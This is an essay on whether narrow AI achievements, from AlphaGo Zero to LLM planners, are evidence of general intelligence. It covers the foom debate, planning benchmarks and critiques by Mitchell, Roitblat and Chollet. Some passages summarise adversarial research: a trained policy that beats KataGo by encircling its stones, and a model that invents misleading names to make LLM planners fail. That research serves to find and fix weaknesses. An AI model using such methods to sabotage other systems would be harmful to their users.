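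In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) first addressed Hanson's view of accumulated knowledge. As he understood it, an AI would need a great deal of such knowledge in each field, which would prevent rapid gains in many fields at once. AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky thought this bore out his earlier remark to Hanson that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap".

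Yudkowsky also argued that if adapting AI to each field took many specialised parts from many companies, a single laboratory should not be able to get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero was a simple program from one laboratory. He thought others could not easily copy it because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise with existing ideas, or both.

His third point was how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, so capabilities could evidently rise very fast even without the self-improvement that most of his case relied on.

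Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He replied that people had played in the same closed world and still needed centuries. He argued that the objection depends on the assumption that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn, and he proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it. He agreed that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but claimed that progress in narrow AI should not look like this if even general AI were going to be slow and specialised.

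Hanson replied that he had never denied that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. They disagreed about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Hanson argued that impressive progress in narrow fields had always been common, but that average progress across all fields had been slow. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

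Hanson placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools that do better than people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far faster than people can, and linear regression, which fits a formula to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. Earlier tools of this kind had not brought human-level AI close, and he expected more to follow AlphaGo Zero.

He agreed that a single tool with a simple design can depend heavily on that design. But most real software combines many tools, and its developers mainly struggle with the complexity of the combination. He thought a broad AI would be like this too, so finding one more good tool was weak evidence of how soon it would arrive. He conceded that, with enough good tools, a few simple combinations might handle almost every job, and whoever found the last tool might gain an enormous lead. He disagreed with this view but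 thought neither side could easily prove its case. The best evidence, he thought, would be how complex the broadest AI systems turned out to be.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about how likely a program like AlphaGo Zero would be if broad AI needed complex combinations of tools. Hanson thought the world would keep producing such programs whether or not it did, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Yudkowsky thought that a world in which broad AI needed so much accumulated knowledge would be unlikely to produce a program that did better without any. One reader told Hanson that AlphaGo Zero's design had made complicated Go-specific parts unnecessary rather than adding another part to a collection. That is a fair point about Go, and it gives the result some weight, but Yudkowsky's conclusion was about gains across many fields, and AlphaGo Zero had been tested in only one.

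AlphaGo Zero also relied more on outside work than "one laboratory" suggests. Its type of network came from image recognition, and its search method came from earlier Go programs. Volunteers soon built open-source versions, including Leela Chess Zero, so the method was soon in use outside DeepMind. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson could change his mind if he saw examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero is arguably an example, though its components were mostly old and it improved performance only at Go.

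### The argument after language models

Language models later provided evidence closer to what Hanson had asked for, since they are much broader than any Go program. Most use one design, the transformer, which also works for images and speech. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of its argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both had a simple, standard design, and developers improved them largely by making them bigger. They beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task.

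This favours Yudkowsky's side if Hanson's view implied that a broad system needs many specialised modules. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued it should be. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction in the original debate that simple designs would generalise so well. Yudkowsky had predicted that a few deep insights would bring AI to human level, which is a slightly different claim. The review attributes recent progress mostly to many small improvements, as Hanson expected.

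Language models, by contrast, depend on human knowledge. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and work hard on choosing the mixture. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules let a program work out what happened in the French Revolution or how to calm a crying baby. The assumption that Yudkowsky asked people to write down has so far held up fairly well, although it concerns what a much more capable AI could do.

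The review also says that neither DeepMind's StarCraft II program nor OpenAI's Dota 2 program could learn without human data. This is wrong about OpenAI's program, which learned through self-play from random weights, although its developers designed intermediate rewards and scripted some of its choices.

The demand for computing power is another point in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky had guessed in the debate that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Since 2012, progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power, and AlphaZero's 5,000 chips were an early sign of this. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later made a related argument, the "bitter lesson", that methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

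A commenter on Yudkowsky's post questioned how much of AlphaZero's win over Stockfish at chess came from its hardware. He estimated that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, and that Stockfish with that much more power might score 0.8 per game against the ordinary version. AlphaZero scored 0.64, counting a draw as half a win. His estimate is very rough, because he treated two different kinds of chip as equivalent and assumed that an alpha-beta program could make good use of so much extra hardware, which Deep Blue's designers had already found difficult.

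It is less clear whether one laboratory can stay far ahead. A year after his first comment, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals before they overtook it, which is a substantial lead but not a lasting one. The review adds that improvements to one AI system now readily help others, which Yudkowsky had doubted. It concludes that Hanson's predictions did slightly better overall, but credits Yudkowsky with some clear successes, such as dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising.

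The original question, whether a self-improving AI could outgrow the rest of the world, remains open. AlphaGo Zero was poor evidence about it because its most useful achievement, learning without human data, depended on a feature of Go that most of the world lacks.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo Zero's successors also had gaps in what they had learned. KataGo, an open-source program trained mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. That program won all 1,048 games when KataGo chose moves with almost no search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

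The attacker plays Go badly enough that ordinary amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the tactic and in early 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, with no computer help during the games.

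Self-play probably explains the gap. KataGo learned from games between copies of itself, and two strong players rarely produce such a ring. Its results against good opponents were so a poor guide to how it would handle unusual positions, even ones a competent human could read. This also weakens the claim that self-play had replaced human Go knowledge, although what KataGo learned was still enough to beat every professional in normal play.

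KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against a network from May 2023 when KataGo barely searched, and none of 400 when it searched more. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it beat the new network too. It used the same basic trick, with the ring at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

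In a 2024 follow-up, researchers tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Such a fault should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact and developers can generate as many games as they like.

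### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Mathematics and programming share some of the features that made Go suitable for self-play. A proof checker or a test can score an attempt automatically, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. But unlike Go, they have no fixed list of moves, since someone writing a proof can introduce any new expression. DeepMind's later systems handle this by using a language model to generate the moves.

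AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Much like AlphaZero in board games, it uses a network to suggest the next step and estimate how close the proof is to completion, and it trains on the successful proofs. Since few problems existed in Lean, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations were inaccurate, but an altered problem can still be useful for training.

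At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each and trained on them before returning to the original.

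The specialised approach did not stay ahead for long. A version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad within the normal time limit. It worked in ordinary language, with no translation into Lean, although Google had given it extra training on mathematical reasoning.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Gemini models generate changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions are changed again. The search is evolutionary and doesn't use the selection formula from AlphaGo Zero.

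AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles four-by-four grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers and, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to larger grids. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

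Google also reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in its data centres. It says another change made one step in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. In that case an AI system helped speed up the training of its own successors, as Yudkowsky had expected, but the gain was small, and engineers chose the task and how to score the results.

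## Language models tested against specialised planners

AlphaProof lost its lead to a general-purpose Gemini model within a year. Automated planning allows a stricter comparison between specialised and general systems, because a program can check every plan and researchers have been improving specialised planners for decades. Until recently, these planners easily outperformed language models.

### Blocks with misleading names

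Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues ran the best-known early tests. They mostly used Blocksworld, in which one hand stacks and unstacks coloured blocks on a table. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes scrambled versions that replace the names of actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. Scrambling makes no difference to a classical planner, because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

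*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) includes a prompt that describes Blocksworld in misleading terms. The model can "attack" an object only if the object has "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". Afterwards the object has "pain". In ordinary Blocksworld, this action is picking up a block that is on the table with nothing on top of it, while the hand is empty.

GPT-3 solved none of 600 tasks with misleading names, and a version trained to follow instructions solved 7, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). A second 2023 paper with the same main title found that the usual measures of difficulty, such as the length of the shortest plan, did not predict which tasks GPT-4 solved. Longer plans are normally harder for search programs to find, so GPT-4 was probably not producing its plans by search.

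Reasoning models did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random strings as names. But these tasks had only three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (mid-2025) reported that the best models still scored 63.4 percent across several domains and had difficulty in the more complex ones.

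### Competition tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later extended it to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had plans of more than 1,000 steps.

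Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. A validation program checked the plan, and a single illegal step counted as failure. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is older but still does well. Corrêa and Seipp had helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

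GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA's 204. DecStar solved 227. This table shows the number of tasks solved by Scorpion Maidu, the best planner overall, and by two of the language models:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
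| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
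| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on which domains the test included. Gemini solved 36 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, but 25 fewer in the other six domains combined. The domains come from a competition track that *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) describes as built to challenge general-purpose planners. A user who could pick the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

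Spanner shows why a language model may have an advantage. A worker walks one way along a path, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. Many planning heuristics ignore the facts that actions make false, so they count one spanner as enough for every nut and don't penalise walking past the others. Anyone who reads the description can see that the worker should pick up plenty of spanners on the way. The Gemini models' published reasoning included strategies of this kind. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This makes for a long plan, but the test accepted valid plans of any length.

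Specialised planners still do better than language models when a simple recipe is not enough or the plan is very long. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the task impossible. Miconic is simpler because the lift can carry passengers one at a time. All three planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks, but with up to 470 passengers, the plans can be very long. If a model got each step right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it would complete a 1,000-step plan only about 37 percent of the time. Even so, GPT-5 once wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

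### Cost and guarantees

The planners ran on one processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solved as many tasks as the planners.

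A classical planner's plans always obey the rules in the PDDL file, and many planners are also guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model guarantees neither. A validator can reject its bad plans, but the user then has no plan and does not know whether the task is impossible or the model made a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage on tasks that require the shortest plan.

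### Scrambled names and recognised domains

To test how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. GPT-5's total fell by 26 percent and DeepSeek-R1's by 41 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 6 percent, to 231. These drops are much smaller than in the early tests, where scrambling the names reduced scores to almost nothing. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it generates before answering) on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

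A model that has seen Sokoban many times might recognise it even when every name is gibberish. In its published reasoning, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so what it had learned about them in training could have helped. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Recognition does not seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score. With scrambled names, it solved 97 tasks instead of 104 in the four domains it recognised, and 134 instead of 141 in the other four, a drop of seven in each group. These small differences are uncertain because the model had only one attempt per task. It solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, although scrambling is unlikely to have made them easier. Chance variation of that size in several domains could also account for much of its 11-task lead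 over Scorpion Maidu.

Random strings are also not the hardest names a model could face. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that cause planning to fail. It proposed a vocabulary, a reasoning model tried to plan with it, and the small model earned a reward if the plan didn't work. A solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution. The tasks were short and came in plain English instead of PDDL. These are the percentages of tasks that two reasoning models solved:

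| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The small model had trained against a different version of DeepSeek, so its misleading names also worked on models it had not encountered in training. When DeepSeek-R1 could see the result of each action before choosing the next, it unlocked the door in 53 percent of cases with misleading names, up from 14 percent without this feedback.

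Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each misleading name. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once the task used its translations. The model could therefore interpret the names and plan separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Both models in the table are older and weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might handle misleading names better. However, Gemini's 231 tasks measure how well it handles meaningless names, which may be easier than misleading ones.

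### Two planning abilities

A total score can also hide differences between the skills that planning requires. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for such differences using a benchmark of 1,040 questions. The benchmark has eight kinds of question about planning tasks, such as which actions are possible now, what the state will be after an action, and whether some fact can ever become true.

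They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If the ability equals the difficulty, p is 0.5. Huang and colleagues compared this single-ability version with versions in which a model has two or more abilities. A two-ability version best balanced fit and simplicity. It calculates a probability for each ability in the same way, then multiplies the two to get the probability of success. Suppose a question gives a model a 0.9 chance on the first ability and 0.2 on the second. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.18, and perfecting the first ability would raise this only to 0.2.

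The first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, covers whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second, structural enumeration, covers which facts and actions are reachable and which facts every plan must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the estimated effect of size was 4.34 on operational reasoning and 0.07 on structural enumeration.

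Another experiment tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on questions about whether a fact can ever become true. The model was right 56.9 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step and 70 percent when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of what was reachable. It usually couldn't produce such a list itself. When it had to write a program to do so, it scored only 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or missed some states.

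This seems to conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, but the two studies tested very different models. Huang and colleagues used only models with public weights and at most 27 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the second ability might appear in larger ones. Another possible explanation is that many competition tasks require little enumeration. Gemini solved all the Spanner tasks, which have an obvious recipe, and a third of the Sokoban tasks, which often require a planner to explore alternatives. Testing Gemini on the 1,040 questions would help show which explanation is right.

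Researchers have given newer models other kinds of planning test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.4 percent of 157 planning tasks, most of them in simulated homes and science laboratories. Its success rate ranged from 15 percent in one simulator to 71.4 percent in another. These tasks do not come as PDDL files, so the result gives little evidence of how Opus 5.5 would compare with Scorpion Maidu.

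### Models that write heuristics and planners

Jendrik Seipp, one of the researchers behind the 360-task comparison, calls using language models as planners "still rarely the best choice" in the abstract of a June 2026 talk (ICAPS, *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, 2026). He says that having a model build parts of a planner is faster, cheaper and uses far less energy. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues for the same approach, in which the model writes a solver for a family of problems once, people or programs verify it, and the solver then runs with little or no further help from the model.

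In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write only the heuristic. For each domain, a model wrote 25 heuristics in Python, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. An ordinary search program then used it on new, usually much larger tasks. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the search program itself applies the rules.

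DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks, while Fast Forward's heuristic solved 243 in the same search program. All the experiments together cost about $7. The project's online leaderboard later added GPT-5, whose heuristics solved 450. That is more than LAMA (396) and Fast Downward Stone Soup, a portfolio of planners (448), even though the language models' heuristics ran in Python, which is much slower than the C++ used by both planners.

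GPT-5 did better at writing heuristics than at planning. When it planned directly, it solved 57 percent of the 360 tasks, the same as LAMA. With its heuristics, the search program solved 62.5 percent of the 720 tasks, compared with LAMA's 55 percent. The two sets contain different tasks, but they come from the same eight domains, and LAMA solved a similar share of each. GPT-5's heuristics still did worse than both planners in Rovers and Sokoban, two of the domains where it also planned badly.

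A model can also write a whole planner for one domain. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write and repeatedly improve Python programs that output plans directly. The programs averaged 0.91 on a score that rewards both solving a task and finding a short plan, compared with 0.93 for the best classical planners and 0.64 for step-by-step prompting. They took about half a second per task, and writing them cost $1.82 per domain.

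Each of these programs works in only one domain. Gestrin and Seipp instead had three models evolve heuristics that work in any domain, as Fast Forward's heuristic does. Each run made 320 rounds of changes and cost between $16 and $33 on average, depending on how much reasoning the models did. The best result solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains outside the training set, compared with 352 for the best of 19 human-designed heuristics.

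That margin probably overstates the improvement, because Gestrin and Seipp chose this heuristic from 18 runs by its performance on the test tasks. The heuristic is also largely a version of Fast Forward's, with added penalties and a faster way to reset its data. The models were not shown Fast Forward's heuristic during the run, so they had presumably learned it from their training text. Two of the other heuristics the researchers highlighted seem to be new designs, but they solved fewer tasks (333 and 306).

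### Heuristics with proofs

None of these methods guarantees the shortest plan. A* does if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal, but testing a heuristic on examples can't prove that for every task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a machine-checked proof in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used.

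The proof has to establish two things: the heuristic is 0 at the goal, and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. If every action costs 1, a heuristic of 10 then needs at least ten actions to reach 0, so it can't be an overestimate. For Miconic, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger must board and leave, which takes two actions. Suppose the lift is on floor 3, one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2, and another from 2 to 1. Then h = 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions, because the lift has to stop twice at one of the two floors.

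GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof for all 13 domains tested, at an average of $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. With a limit of five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, and Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. Most of the difference came from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30. In the other nine domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion did better in four of them.

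Three of the 13 domains were new and unpublished, so the model could not have learned them from its training text. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 tasks in these domains, while Scorpion solved 51. This is good evidence that the model could apply what it knew about heuristics to unfamiliar domains, although the researchers ran the process only once per domain.

The proofs rely on assumptions, such as a lift passenger having only one destination. LeanPlan rejects any task that breaks them, as three of the 1,170 test tasks did. The same checks exposed an error in the competition's training set, where one task listed a floor tile as both occupied and clear. The proofs do not cover whether the PDDL file describes the real problem correctly. Pereira and colleagues tested only a simple form of PDDL in which every action has the same cost.

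### From general training to a narrow skill

Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro for a wide range of uses, and on these eight domains it planned about as well as programs that specialists had refined for decades. The testers gave it the PDDL files, two examples and a checklist, but no heuristic or search program. The result is therefore better evidence of a general method than the classical planners' success, and it supports the claim that general training can produce a narrow skill.

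The reverse claim, that building a narrow skill leads to general ability, needs different evidence. Scorpion Maidu solved nearly as many tasks but can only plan. Even language models trained specifically on planning have usually failed to generalise to larger tasks, as Corrêa and colleagues note, let alone to new domains.

It is also unclear how general the training behind Gemini's and GPT-5's results was. GPT-4.1 could already write essays and code, but it solved only 20 of the 360 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better because OpenAI trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning. If those problems included many puzzles like Blocksworld, GPT-5's planning ability would come more from practice on similar tasks and less from general training.

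## The arguments for and against treating narrow success as evidence

When a program succeeds at a narrow task, as Deep Blue did at chess, some commentators call it a step toward general intelligence, while others say the result means nothing. Most of their arguments are older than language models, and some look stronger or weaker now that these models exist.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to doubt that programs would ever do it well. One of his examples was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen to work out that "pen" here means a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could have enough everyday knowledge to get such sentences right in general, however well it handled easier ones.

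The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Bar-Hillel, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the view that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

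Mitchell, a computer scientist, made this the first of four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfident predictions about AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow success brings general intelligence closer only if more work of the same kind would eventually lead there.
2. In the past, work of the same kind has usually stalled, most often because programs lacked common sense.
3. So a narrow success is not, by itself, a reason to think that general intelligence is closer.

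The historical claim in the second premise is accurate. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Expert systems raised similar hopes in the 1980s, but they often failed in situations their rules did not cover, because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense they never wrote down.

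However, one of Mitchell's own examples is now the best counterexample to her argument. She lists Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as systems that people had called first steps toward general intelligence. Deep Blue led to no broader system, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. But GPT-3 could attempt a new task given a few examples in a prompt, and OpenAI developed it into the much broader models behind ChatGPT. Mitchell also listed conversational companions among the technologies that were proving much harder than expected, but within two years of her paper, millions of people were talking to chatbots.

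Mitchell and Dreyfus objected to treating every narrow success as a step toward broader systems. GPT-3 refutes only the stronger claim that no narrow success is such a step, which their objection doesn't require. It is also debatable whether GPT-3 was a narrow success. OpenAI trained it on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, but it could already translate, answer questions and write simple programs. That breadth was a much better reason to expect broader successors than a high score on any one of those tasks would have been. Stuart Dreyfus's analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to get closer to the moon shows that some first steps lead nowhere, but it doesn't help identify which ones.

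### What a passed test reveals

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, raises a different objection, which applies even to very impressive results. Passing a test that a generally intelligent system would pass does not prove that a system has general intelligence, because it could have passed in some other way. Similarly, Roitblat notes, knowing that the cookies are missing does not reveal who took them. People who infer general intelligence from a passed test are committing the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent.

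A chessboard puzzle shows how two very different methods can produce the same answer. Someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try every arrangement and report that none works. It could also use the fact that a domino always covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. Both methods produce the answer "no", but the second works for many other boards, while the first has to start again on each one.

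The name of a test can hide this problem. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that lead programmers to believe part of a program understands. He suggested renaming that part G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests with names like "reading comprehension". Programs beat the human scores on several of these tests, partly by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and the press then reported that computers read better than people.

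Roitblat's argument sets too high a standard for evidence. Almost all scientific evidence affirms the consequent. A theory predicts a result, the result appears, and scientists become more confident in the theory without having proved it. Missing cookies don't prove that a particular child took them, but they are a reason to suspect a child who was in the kitchen more than one who was at school.

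Testers can also look for cases where the two methods would behave differently. The number of domino arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the board, while counting colours stays easy. A program that immediately gives the right answer for a 100-by-100 board is therefore probably not trying every arrangement. Corrêa and colleagues did something similar when they scrambled the names in planning tasks. Roitblat himself calls for experiments that test whether an ability is general.

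Roitblat also argues that language models have an "anthropogenic debt", because people supply the training data, the network's design, the prompt and the choice of problem, leaving the machine only to adjust numbers. He compares this to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across it. This describes Deep Blue or MYCIN well, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model. People designed GPT-5 once, and it then attempted thousands of tasks with little more than a prompt for each, so the human work per task is small. Roitblat adds that current models can report only insights that people have already published. That is hard to reconcile with AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying grids of numbers, although people chose that problem and decided how to score the answers.

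### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy because animals have been evolving those abilities for a very long time, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and people are comparatively bad at it.

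If he is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor measure of a machine's progress. People admire a chess champion because they find chess hard, but chess may be among the easier things to program. Mitchell applies this to DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging domains. She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's point that charades is far harder for machines than Go, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

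Moravec's paradox can also support the opposite conclusion. If chess and Go turned out to be easier than they looked, then mathematics, programming and much scientific work might too, and machines could do much valuable work long before they could tidy a kitchen. The results at the Mathematical Olympiad fit this reading. The paradox is therefore a reason to give less weight to success at tasks that people find hard, and more weight to success at tasks that people find so easy that nobody had thought of them as achievements, such as holding an ordinary conversation.

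### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, as AlphaZero's did. Because the skill may come from either source, it is little evidence of the system's own ability to handle something new. Chollet concludes that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills.

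He gave this definition a mathematical form. Leaving out some weights and averages, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution the system could not have obtained just by finding the simplest way to handle its training examples. If the test repeats the training examples, the difficulty is 0 and so is the score, however well the system performs on the test.

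Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The second has priors of 0.8 and needs experience of 2.2, so it scores 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The programs would get equal results on a test of skill, but the first is five times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. Chollet therefore also designed a practical test, ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so specialised knowledge helps little. Roitblat doubts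 that this is enough. He suggests that developers could generate a huge number of grids, pay people to label the rules, and train a model on the labels, in which case the labellers would have done the reasoning.

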